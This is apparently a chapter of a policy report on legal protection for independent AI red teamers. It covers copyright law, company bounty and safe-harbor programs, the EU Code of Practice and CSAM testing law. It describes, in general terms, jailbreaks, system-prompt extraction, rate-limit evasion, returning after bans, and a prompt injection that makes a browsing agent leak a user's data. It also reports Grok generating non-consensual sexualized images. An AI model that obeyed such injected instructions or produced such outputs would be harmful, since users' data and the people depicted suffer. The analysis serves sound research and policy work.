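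Three groups opposed the exemption. ACT | The App Association said the exemption's scope was undefined and could damage every software market. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which are behind the copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the locks on films. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, objected that supporters had not identified any lock they needed to bypass. Its representative told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

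The worry about disc players was a fair objection to the draft wording, but Perlmutter could address it by narrowing the exemption. The complaint about missing locks was much more damaging.

### Why the Register recommended refusal

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to what the evidence covered, which was testing company-hosted generative AI without the company's permission. Nobody had shown that section 1201 was obstructing research on AI in household devices or on models that people run themselves. For the self-run models, she cited the safe harbor paper's explanation of why red teamers favored Meta's downloadable models.

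Perlmutter thought that the supporters' research was probably lawful and that, if it copied anything protected, all four fair use factors would favor them. She was less sure what copyrighted work they would be accessing. Someone who chats with a hosted model may reach only the programs that pass messages back and forth, and no court had conclusively settled whether copyright protects the model itself.

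The petition failed on causation because Perlmutter attributed the restrictions on research to "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms", not to section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from suspending an account, changing a model in the middle of a study or withholding technical data. She quoted the safe harbor paper against its authors, since it says that legal safe harbors don't prevent suspensions.

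The evidence about particular studies supports her. Gelei Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several chatbots for their 2024 paper *Masterkey*. They left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of the main experiment because it worked best in Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. They ran only a small test on Ernie, so they learned less about its safeguards than about those of ChatGPT, Bing or Bard. But they didn't write that fear of the law had kept them from getting around the suspensions. Reid Southen finished his project despite Midjourney's bans, and nothing in the record showed that the company had threatened him under section 1201.

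Supporters answered that the law had a "chilling effect": researchers avoided lawful work for fear of being sued. Perlmutter doubted that this fear had an objective basis. She did not require evidence of a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but nobody had named a single project that a researcher had changed or dropped because of section 1201.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, disagreed. It believed the researchers who described this fear. It also argued that section 1201 was still relevant when a user agreement applied, because breaking an agreement may carry a smaller penalty than breaking a federal statute. A researcher might therefore risk breaking the agreement but not the statute.

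NTIA's argument is a good reason not to assume that terms of service were the only obstacle. Perlmutter relied partly on published studies, which leave out abandoned research. But the exemption's supporters had months to collect examples from researchers who had given up, anonymously if necessary, and produced none that mentioned section 1201. On the evidence she had, Perlmutter was right that accounts and terms were the main obstacle, though the statute may still have deterred some researchers.

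Perlmutter also thought an exemption could backfire. If the government exempted good-faith researchers from section 1201 for jailbreaking a chatbot, people might infer that everyone else who did it was breaking the law.

### Jailbreaks, rate limits and new accounts

For each technique, Perlmutter asked whether the company's safeguard was an access control that section 1201 protects and whether the tester circumvented it. NTIA reached the same conclusions, except about one kind of jailbreak.

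Jailbreaking bypasses the restrictions companies place on a model's answers, which include filters on prompts and replies, hidden instructions, and extra training. Perlmutter found that none of these works like a lock. A customer needs no special information to get past them, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts already produces an answer. The line between allowed and blocked content is also blurred, and in one study OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even without an attack.

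Perlmutter also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything. The system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other, and the safeguard stays in place but fails to stop it. She thought the strings of seemingly random text that some testers add to a prompt to defeat a model's training came closest to circumvention, but even they might not qualify.

NTIA made an exception for a jailbreak that extracts the system prompt, which developers train models to keep secret. This kind of jailbreak supports the most plausible section 1201 claim against a tester, because the tester obtains a specific hidden text. The claim still fits the statute awkwardly, because the definition describes a barrier that opens for people who supply the right information, and an ordinary customer has no authorized way to open the system prompt. Perlmutter kept to her view that jailbreak prompts, as the record described them,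 were unlikely to violate section 1201. A cautious tester would still treat this kind of jailbreak as riskier than the others.

A rate limit caps how many prompts a customer can send in a given time. The Hacking Policy Council said testers get around it with "automated backoff", in which their software waits longer after each error message. Perlmutter replied that this is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and that OpenAI shows customers how to do it in its documentation.

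The council also mentioned rotating IP addresses, which makes one person's requests appear to come from many places. This is evasion, but Perlmutter doubted that a rate limit controls access in the statutory sense, since it only requires people not to send more prompts. She also cited a 2016 ruling in which a federal court in Indiana held that a website's block on traffic from certain internet providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. She admitted that the evidence on IP rotation was thin, so her conclusion about it is less secure than the one about backoff.

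A login system is clearly an access control, and a tester who broke into one through a back door could violate section 1201. A banned tester who opens a new account, however, logs in with a valid password issued by the service. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use them.

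Perlmutter found that returning after a personal ban falls outside section 1201, though she added in a footnote that she was not approving of the practice. Under the CFAA, it is among the riskiest things a tester can do. The two laws differ because section 1201 concerns how a tester got past an access control, while the CFAA concerns whether the tester was allowed in.

### What the refusal means for a tester

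The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

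Supporters quickly found something to like in the refusal. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* is fairly measured in its title. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* goes further, calling the reasoning "actually good news" and reporting that the Office had "clarified" that jailbreak prompts and new accounts alone don't violate section 1201. That is firmer than Perlmutter's finding, which was that violations were unlikely on the evidence before her, and a court could disagree. Still, a researcher who receives a threatening letter can now point to a detailed opinion from the Copyright Office, which may help her more than an exemption with conditions she couldn't meet.

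The refusal doesn't affect account closures or contract claims, but it leaves a gap in protection for researchers who need to break a digital lock. For example, a researcher might decrypt the speech model stored in a smart speaker to study it, and decryption is one of the acts listed in section 1201. If she is looking for a flaw that lets strangers listen in, the security research exemption should cover her. If she is testing whether the speaker misunderstands some accents more than others, it may not.

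NTIA had proposed closing part of this gap by reading "security flaw" to include biased or discriminatory output. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the security exemption. She added that the exemption would still have excluded most of the supporters' research, because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization.

NTIA also wanted the new AI exemption to apply without the operator's permission. Perlmutter called that a "dramatic expansion" and had serious reservations. She objected that testers would be using servers they had no legal right to access, and that the cost of answering huge numbers of prompts might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. Her concern about cost is reasonable for testers using free accounts but weaker for those who pay for each prompt.

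### The round that began in 2026

Perlmutter invited supporters to return if they could show that section 1201 was harming AI research and suggested that Congress might act instead. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (April 2026) noted that the AI petition had failed and that the next set of exemptions was due in 2027.

The U.S. Copyright Office opened the 2027 rulemaking cycle in June 2026 and took petitions until August 24. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew serious opposition and will need new evidence. The security research exemption is therefore on course to continue until October 2030.

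The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its overview of the round does not list the classes' subjects, so it is unclear whether anyone has renewed the AI request. Supporters had until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

A renewed AI petition would have a better chance if it focused on locks that researchers have to break, such as encryption on a model inside a device they own. It could ask to widen the security exemption to cover bias, a change nobody formally requested last time. It would also need at least a few researchers willing to describe a test they gave up because of section 1201, rather than out of fear of losing an account.

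## Which protections companies and regulators have adopted

After the Copyright Office's refusal, testers still depended mainly on what AI companies chose to promise them. Those promises have improved unevenly since 2024. The bounty platform HackerOne wrote a standard promise that covers uninvited testers, but named no AI developer that had adopted it. OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety flaws, though not for ordinary jailbreaks. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI models offers the strongest protection, including a ban on retaliating against testers through their accounts, but it protects only evaluators whom the company has agreed to admit.

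### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, a ready-made statement that a company can attach to its bounty or disclosure program. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues and the 2025 follow-up among the recommendations it reflects.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction of "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". An unintended outcome could be a racist job reference, which most security safe harbors would not cover. The tester must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. Some bias research fits the second condition awkwardly, because a discriminatory hiring tool hurts applicants, while its user is the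 employer.

HackerOne's older definition of security research covers only people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith purposes. The AI definition omits "solely", which may help testers with mixed motives, such as an artist who wants to expose a flaw in an image generator and also complain about its maker.

A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue good-faith testers or report them to the authorities, even if they bypass its technical protections. Voatz's referral of a student's test to state officials shows why the promise not to report testers matters. Companies that adopt the statement also exempt testers from terms that would interfere with their research, though only "on a limited basis". If somebody else takes legal action against a tester, these companies will say on request that the tester acted in good faith, but they don't offer to pay for a lawyer.

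The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while its program is active. Suppose a small firm builds a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI. The firm can authorize tests of its own software, but a jailbreak of the chatbot is usually also a jailbreak of the rented model, and the firm's promise does not bind OpenAI. The clinics in the earlier example faced the same problem with their cloud providers.

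The statement doesn't mention account suspension. The exemption from terms might help a tester who appeals a suspension, since a company that has waived a rule has a poor reason to suspend someone for breaking it. But the exemption doesn't stop the company's software from suspending the account.

HackerOne's guide addresses who should judge good faith better than the statement does. It advises that an organization should not decide this alone, and that the two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common best practices. However, HackerOne wrote that advice about security research and named nobody to settle a dispute. The guide also rules out removing protection retroactively, which is what McKeown worried about in the Uber case.

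HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor for every new program, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, so a company would find it harder to quietly withdraw the protection after a test it disliked. Opting in doesn't add any systems to the program's scope, so a tester still has to check whether the company's chatbot is included.

Companies have their own reasons to adopt it. HackerOne argues that researchers may come to prefer programs that display its badge, and that authorizing research beforehand may help distinguish a test from a data breach that some privacy laws require a company to report. HackerOne sells the platform companies would use for this, so it has an interest in making adoption sound attractive.

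There is little evidence that leading AI developers have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not list it as an adopter. In the record of Anthropic's public bounty from May 7, 2026, the AI safe harbor field is blank, which does not show that Anthropic refused it. That day, Anthropic also closed an older disclosure program, which had HackerOne's security safe harbor switched on but the AI field left blank (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, a competing platform. CyberScoop described both developers as keeping tighter control over their own research programs.

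### OpenAI's public bounty and private campaigns

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the program concerns agents. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a victim's browsing agent reads them and sends the victim's private information to the attacker. OpenAI accepts a report of such an attack if the attack works at least 50 percent of the time.

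That threshold requires testers to measure how often an attack succeeds, but it excludes some serious flaws. If an attack worked on one agent in ten, an attacker who reached 1,000 people's agents could still expect about 100 victims.

OpenAI also accepts reports of agents that take other harmful actions, flaws that expose its proprietary information, and ways to get around account controls such as suspensions and bans. The last category could help testers because evading a ban without permission is legally dangerous, and a bounty that invites the test lets a tester argue that the company authorized it beforehand.

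OpenAI's permission to test its agents doesn't extend to other companies' services. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI requires tests of MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third party involved. A tester might therefore have permission to attack an agent but not the email service the agent uses.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the program pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues with clear steps for fixing them. OpenAI decides the amount.

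OpenAI's reward program treats ordinary jailbreaks as out of scope. It gives mild examples, such as a model using rude language or providing information that people can easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may consider a reward if a flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. This leaves unclear whether a serious jailbreak with no obvious fix would qualify.

As of November 2025, OpenAI's security bounty excluded model safety issues. OpenAI wrote in the rules that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form, without a reward.

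A tester can have OpenAI's safe harbor protection for a jailbreak that it won't pay for. The security program's rules promised safe harbor for research on model issues that follows OpenAI's policy, even though jailbreaks earned no reward. SecurityWeek reports that the newer safety bounty uses those rules with additions, so the promise probably carries over.

OpenAI based its policy on disclose.io, a project that publishes standard clauses for companies to copy. The project's Safe Harbor clause treats research that follows a company's policy as authorized under anti-hacking laws and exempts that research from terms of service that would interfere with it. Companies can change the clause's wording, so a tester needs to read OpenAI's published version.

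OpenAI's security rules require testers to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team permits disclosure. The team aims to do so within 90 days, but this is not a firm deadline. If the team never answers, the rules don't clearly let the tester publish.

OpenAI selects who can test its models for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications from August 25 to September 15 and began testing on September 16. The challenge was to find one universal prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The program offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

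On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later campaign of this type into an ongoing private program and raised the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. They also need an existing ChatGPT account, which could be a problem for researchers OpenAI has banned.

### Safe harbors at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's promise not to sue covers technical flaws much more clearly than it covers jailbreaks. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers misconfigured systems and similar vulnerabilities but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic still asks people to report jailbreaks by email. An outsider who does so gives the company evidence that she broke its usage policy, without a clear promise that the company won't act on that evidence.

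Anthropic's public bounty policy, published in May 2026, similarly puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. Anthropic will "generally presume" good faith if a tester follows the rules, but it keeps the "final and sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024. The presumption gives testers some protection, because the company would at least look inconsistent if it punished someone who had followed every rule.

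If Anthropic changes its policy, vulnerabilities already disclosed to it remain under the old version, but the policy doesn't specify which version applies to tests that are finished but not yet reported. New rules could therefore apply to a tester who is still checking her results, much as the rules changed for the student who tested Voatz.

Anthropic runs a separate, invitation-only program for jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material, and makes the model answer a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted testers can use a version with the same model and filters as the company's most advanced product. Unlike other outsiders, they don't have to pay for each prompt, and they have permission to make forbidden requests.

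In return, participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish the data from their tests indefinitely. Testers in its public bounty may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to try to stop them, but the jailbreak program has no such exception.

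SecurityWeek reported that Google's bounty for AI products also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and alignment issues. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other people is hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, and it had trouble deciding when two jailbreaks were the same. It planned grants for selected researchers instead.

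These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't explain why a company would need to keep the right to sue or suspend the person who found one. It can promise not to do either without offering a reward.

Meta's policy has a clearer warning about data than about AI outputs. A tester who accidentally comes across someone else's data must stop, tell Meta what she saw and delete it. If she continues, Meta may treat this as a lack of good faith and withdraw its safe harbor from her. This rule would have settled part of the argument over Wesley Wineberg's use of Instagram's storage keys, because it specifies when a tester must stop.

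Meta's main bounty program rewards people who report vulnerabilities that create a risk to security or privacy, and Meta decides how much to pay. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million. It also published details of which reports about generative AI it would accept.

A February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, which shares several authors with the 2024 proposal, found that no major developer yet had comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies leave much of that gap open. They are clearest about ordinary security work and about jailbreak tests by people the company has chosen.

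### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The chapter names four such risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

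Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own staff. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a company could use it to avoid outside testing by setting high requirements for evaluators or searching half-heartedly.

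Once a model is on the market, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), if it has one. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which would let them make the same comparison that researchers make by removing the refusals from a downloaded model.

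The Code bars signatories from taking "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Suspending an evaluator's account because of her test would be the obvious example of technical retaliation. To keep this protection, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

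That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This limit is much shorter than the 90 days in the 2024 proposal, whereas the private jailbreak programs require indefinite secrecy. The exception matters because a company would want longer secrecy for a finding such as a working method for getting help with a biological weapon.

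Each company publishes criteria for choosing these evaluators and decides who meets them, although the Code calls the evaluators independent. A researcher who tests through an ordinary account can't rely on the ban on retaliation just because she avoids harm and reports what she finds.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the protections for evaluators. Meta refused to sign. It must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance by other means, and it has not made the Code's promise about retaliation.

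The Commission, the EU's executive body, gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information a company supplies is not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

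The Commission's power removes the need for the developer's consent, which every bounty requires. An expert working for the Commission doesn't have to persuade the developer that she is acting in good faith, and the developer can't choose a friendlier expert. But the Commission must first decide that a model is worth investigating. Outsiders are useful partly because they find problems that nobody has thought to investigate, and the Commission's power doesn't protect them while they look.

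### How far the three meet the 2024 demands

The table compares the HackerOne statement, the OpenAI bounty and the EU Code with the main demands of the 2024 proposal.

| 2024 demand | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit | Yes, if the company adopts it and the tester reports to that company | Probably, under the security bounty's safe harbor | Yes, for evaluators the company admits |
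| No suspension | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the launch announcement | Yes, for evaluators the company admits |
| An outside judge of good faith | None named, though HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone | None named in the launch announcement | None named, though the Code sets conditions and the Commission supervises |
| Harmful outputs covered | Yes, as unintended outcomes | Some, but not general jailbreaks | Those connected with systemic risks |
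| Publication allowed | Not mentioned | After OpenAI's release, which it aims to give within 90 days | Yes, normally after no more than 30 business days |

Each of these protections would help Joan Petrie, the hypothetical student who wanted to test a chatbot's vaccine advice in Somali, in a different way. If the company had adopted HackerOne's statement, it could not sue her, but its software could still close her account on the sixth day. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably give her a safe harbor but no payment, because a false vaccine notice is a model output and not a discrete bug, and it could still close her account.

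Under the EU Code, Petrie could keep her account and publish within weeks, but a company would first have to accept her application. A company looking for experts on biological weapons might reject a doctoral student who studies bad medical advice. It could also argue that false vaccine notices are not among the systemic risks the Code covers, although a large campaign of them might count as harmful manipulation.

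None of the three gives her an outside reviewer who could quickly reverse a suspension. Most of the progress since 2024 has therefore been in protecting against lawsuits, although suspension was the more immediate risk.

### Testing by invitation

Several newer arrangements increase outside scrutiny but do not protect independent testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding outside experts as evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028.

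People inside a company could answer questions that no customer can. They might examine a model before release, read the logs to see how often a safeguard fails, or check the company's account of an incident. Holz noted that outsiders could not check such accounts.

The evaluators' independence depends on details that a pledge can leave vague, such as who selects and pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they may publish findings it dislikes. An evaluator who has full access but needs permission to publish may improve a company's safety without telling the public much about it. The EU Code's limit on publication delays would be useful to copy.

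A company can't cancel a legally required audit after a bad result. But auditors usually check whether the company has met a set of requirements. An auditor might confirm that a developer tests its model for dangerous biological advice, as it promised, without checking how the model answers in Somali. Southen looked for copied film stills although nobody had commissioned him to. Invited and uninvited testers therefore tend to find different things, and neither group replaces the other.

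### The developers' case for controlled access

Developers argue that they can't safely give every self-described researcher the same freedom. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* addresses the problem that defenders and intruders make much the same requests. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work, and it offers trusted customers fewer restrictions.

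The argument for selecting testers is strongest in campaigns on biological weapons, where a full answer to the test questions could be dangerous even if the tester reports it. Selection also lets a company offer testers things it could not offer everyone, such as free prompts or a version with weaker safeguards. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the questions secret so that the company can reuse them.

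Critics reply that when explicit permission is available only through selective programs, some people are missing from the field and some problems get less attention. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the 2024 proposal, said that researchers feared losing their accounts and perhaps also their chances of a job at the companies they tested.

A safe harbor can't do much about the fear of losing a future job, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may avoid embarrassing it whatever its policy promises. The other parts of the reply are harder for developers to answer, because their selective programs focus on the dangers they already take most seriously. For example, a campaign about ten biological questions won't reveal that a model gives worse medical advice in one language than another.

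The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company could keep its biological testing private, with vetted testers and secret questions, and still promise not to sue or suspend an outsider who tests for bias, bad medical advice or copied pictures. Those outputs can do harm at scale, but one more example on a researcher's laptop endangers almost nobody, so the developers' best argument for controlling access doesn't apply to this kind of testing.

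A company would still have to watch for people posing as researchers, but it can tolerate some mistakes on low-risk subjects. An impostor who gets 200 rude jokes out of a chatbot before the company notices does little harm, whereas wrongly suspending a real researcher might end a study that nobody else was planning to do.

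## Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

An AI developer can waive its own rules for a tester, but it can't legalize generating sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images is generally a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, and neither country has a general exception for research. A developer's employees therefore face much the same criminal risk as an outsider with an ordinary account. Company safe harbors like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed can't protect either group from prosecution.

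Only the state can permit testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse imagery. The UK has passed a law that lets ministers permit such tests, but testers can't use it until ministers make detailed regulations. In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has asked Congress to give testers similar legal protection. Without it, developers have to judge indirectly whether their safeguards would stop a customer who wanted this material.

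### What US law forbids

Federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or knowingly possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the statutes call child pornography. The definition covers sexually explicit images of real children, computer-generated images indistinguishable from them, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist.

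The Constitution limits these laws. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, because it covered images that were not obscene and were made without real children. Pfefferkorn examined how this body of law applies to AI in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. In brief, she writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. This distinction doesn't help a tester much, because a tester can't know which kind of image a model will produce until it produces one.

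The closest thing to an exception is a defense to possession charges for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover producing one. A tester measuring how often a safeguard fails would also need many attempts, which could produce three or more images.

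Pfefferkorn, writing on Techdirt, explains that online platforms must also promptly report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it, but need not look for it. If an outsider tested a hosted model, the provider might therefore report her before she could explain herself. A developer that tests its own model may acquire knowledge it then has to report, which it can avoid by not testing. There are good reasons for the reporting duty, but it and the lack of a research exception give a cautious company's lawyers two arguments against testing.

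Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report all AI-generated material, including legal material, and overload a reporting system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. Images from tests would add to that load. Investigators might also search for a child who doesn't exist unless the reports identified the images as test results.

### What developers and outsiders can test instead

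The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, advises companies to imitate how offenders misuse AI systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries" (Tech Coalition, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*). These two aims conflict for image generators, so companies stay within the law by testing a capability close to the one they are worried about.

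One option is to check the training data. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* mentions a report by David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which documented abuse material in a major dataset. A developer can compare its files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so that nobody has to look at the pictures, but this finds only images that investigators have already catalogued. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cautions that cleaning the data may not be enough, since a model can combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Cleaning the dataset therefore reduces the danger but does not show that the model is safe.

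A developer can also test whether the model produces lawful sexual images of adults. Finding that it can't is reassuring, though not conclusive. If it can, the test provides little evidence about whether it would produce sexual images of children, because companies often block those with separate, stricter filters. The test provides almost no evidence about this for services that deliberately allow adult content.

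The company can test those filters separately. Its engineers could disconnect the image generator from the filter that screens requests, so that no picture can result, and measure what the filter blocks. They still wouldn't know what the generator would do with a request that got through, or whether a second filter would catch the result. An outsider can't separate the parts of a hosted product this way.

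The last substitute is to count the abuse after it happens. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. These figures show that the problem is real and probably growing, though they also depend on how hard analysts look. They don't generally show which model made an image or which safeguard failed, and they come too late to protect the children whose likenesses appear in the images.

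An independent tester is worse off than the developer in nearly every case. She can examine a public dataset, ideally with a child-protection organization that may lawfully handle any matches, and report what she comes across. But she has no lawful way to directly test a company's claim that its safeguards for children work.

### The proposed US safe harbor

According to Tech Policy Press, Pfefferkorn recommends a federal safe harbor that would let technology companies rigorously red team AI models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Tech Policy Press also reports that Arkansas has added an exception for testing to its own law. That exception is of limited use because a state can't protect anyone from a federal charge.

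Pfefferkorn repeated her argument in The New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of people without their consent. She wrote that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution", in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. She argued that companies avoid this testing out of fear, partly because the law doesn't reliably distinguish honest testers from people who mean harm. She called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

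The Grok affair supports her proposal less than it may seem to. Federal law did not prevent xAI from checking whether Grok would sexualize pictures of adults, which would have given it ample warning. The legal risk explains why a careful company might not run the same test with pictures of children, but it doesn't explain a failure to run the lawful test with adults.

Newser reports that Pfefferkorn compared the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. The comparison shows the government can learn to treat testers differently from criminals. But the department could withdraw a similar policy for CSAM, which makes such a policy a weak basis for asking employees to risk a long prison sentence, so she is right to ask for a statute.

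Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Gus Bilirakis that would ban child pornography produced using AI. As of June 16, 2026, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. The tracker's description mentions only the ban, which by itself would not give testers any legal protection.

### The UK's testing defense

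British law is clearer about whether an AI image counts as child sexual abuse imagery. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that less realistic images may fall under a separate law from 2009. Having a legitimate reason is a defense to possessing an image, but the 1978 Act has no such general defense for making one. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, concluded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (Home Office, 2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they want to test whether a model can produce such images.

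On November 12, 2025, the government proposed amending a bill to give authorized testers a legal defense. The bill already included a power to authorize tests of child sexual abuse image-generators, which are tools made for producing this material. The amendments extended that power to any technology that somebody might use to produce it, including an ordinary commercial model. They also covered extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent.

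The result is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which came into force on June 29, 2026. It lets a minister make regulations that create the defense, but both houses of Parliament must approve them, and the minister must then authorize particular testers. There is no clear public sign that the regulations have been made or that any tester has been authorized. An authorization could attract little attention because Parliament doesn't vote on it, but the regulations would attract more.

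The government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and according to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorize government staff. The Act doesn't require testers to belong to any particular type of organization, so an independent researcher could in principle apply. She would have to persuade a minister and, if the regulations provide for it, pay a fee toward the cost of running the system.

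The safeguards also depend on the regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, promised the House of Lords rigorous conditions, oversight and mandatory safeguards. The Act itself allows but does not require regulations to attach conditions to an authorization, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make a breach of conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The regulations will also need to settle whether a tester who breaks a minor condition keeps her defense to the much more serious charge of making the images.

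The minister's authorization replaces the owner's consent only for the listed crimes. In England and Wales, these include making indecent photographs of children and possessing an image-generator, but not unauthorized access under the Computer Misuse Act. The authorization doesn't override a contract either, so an authorized charity testing a hosted chatbot would still need the developer's cooperation. Otherwise, the developer could close its account. The charity needs only the minister's permission to test a model it has downloaded, as long as the license allows this. The same is true of a tool seized from criminals, which the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says approved organizations could possess for testing.

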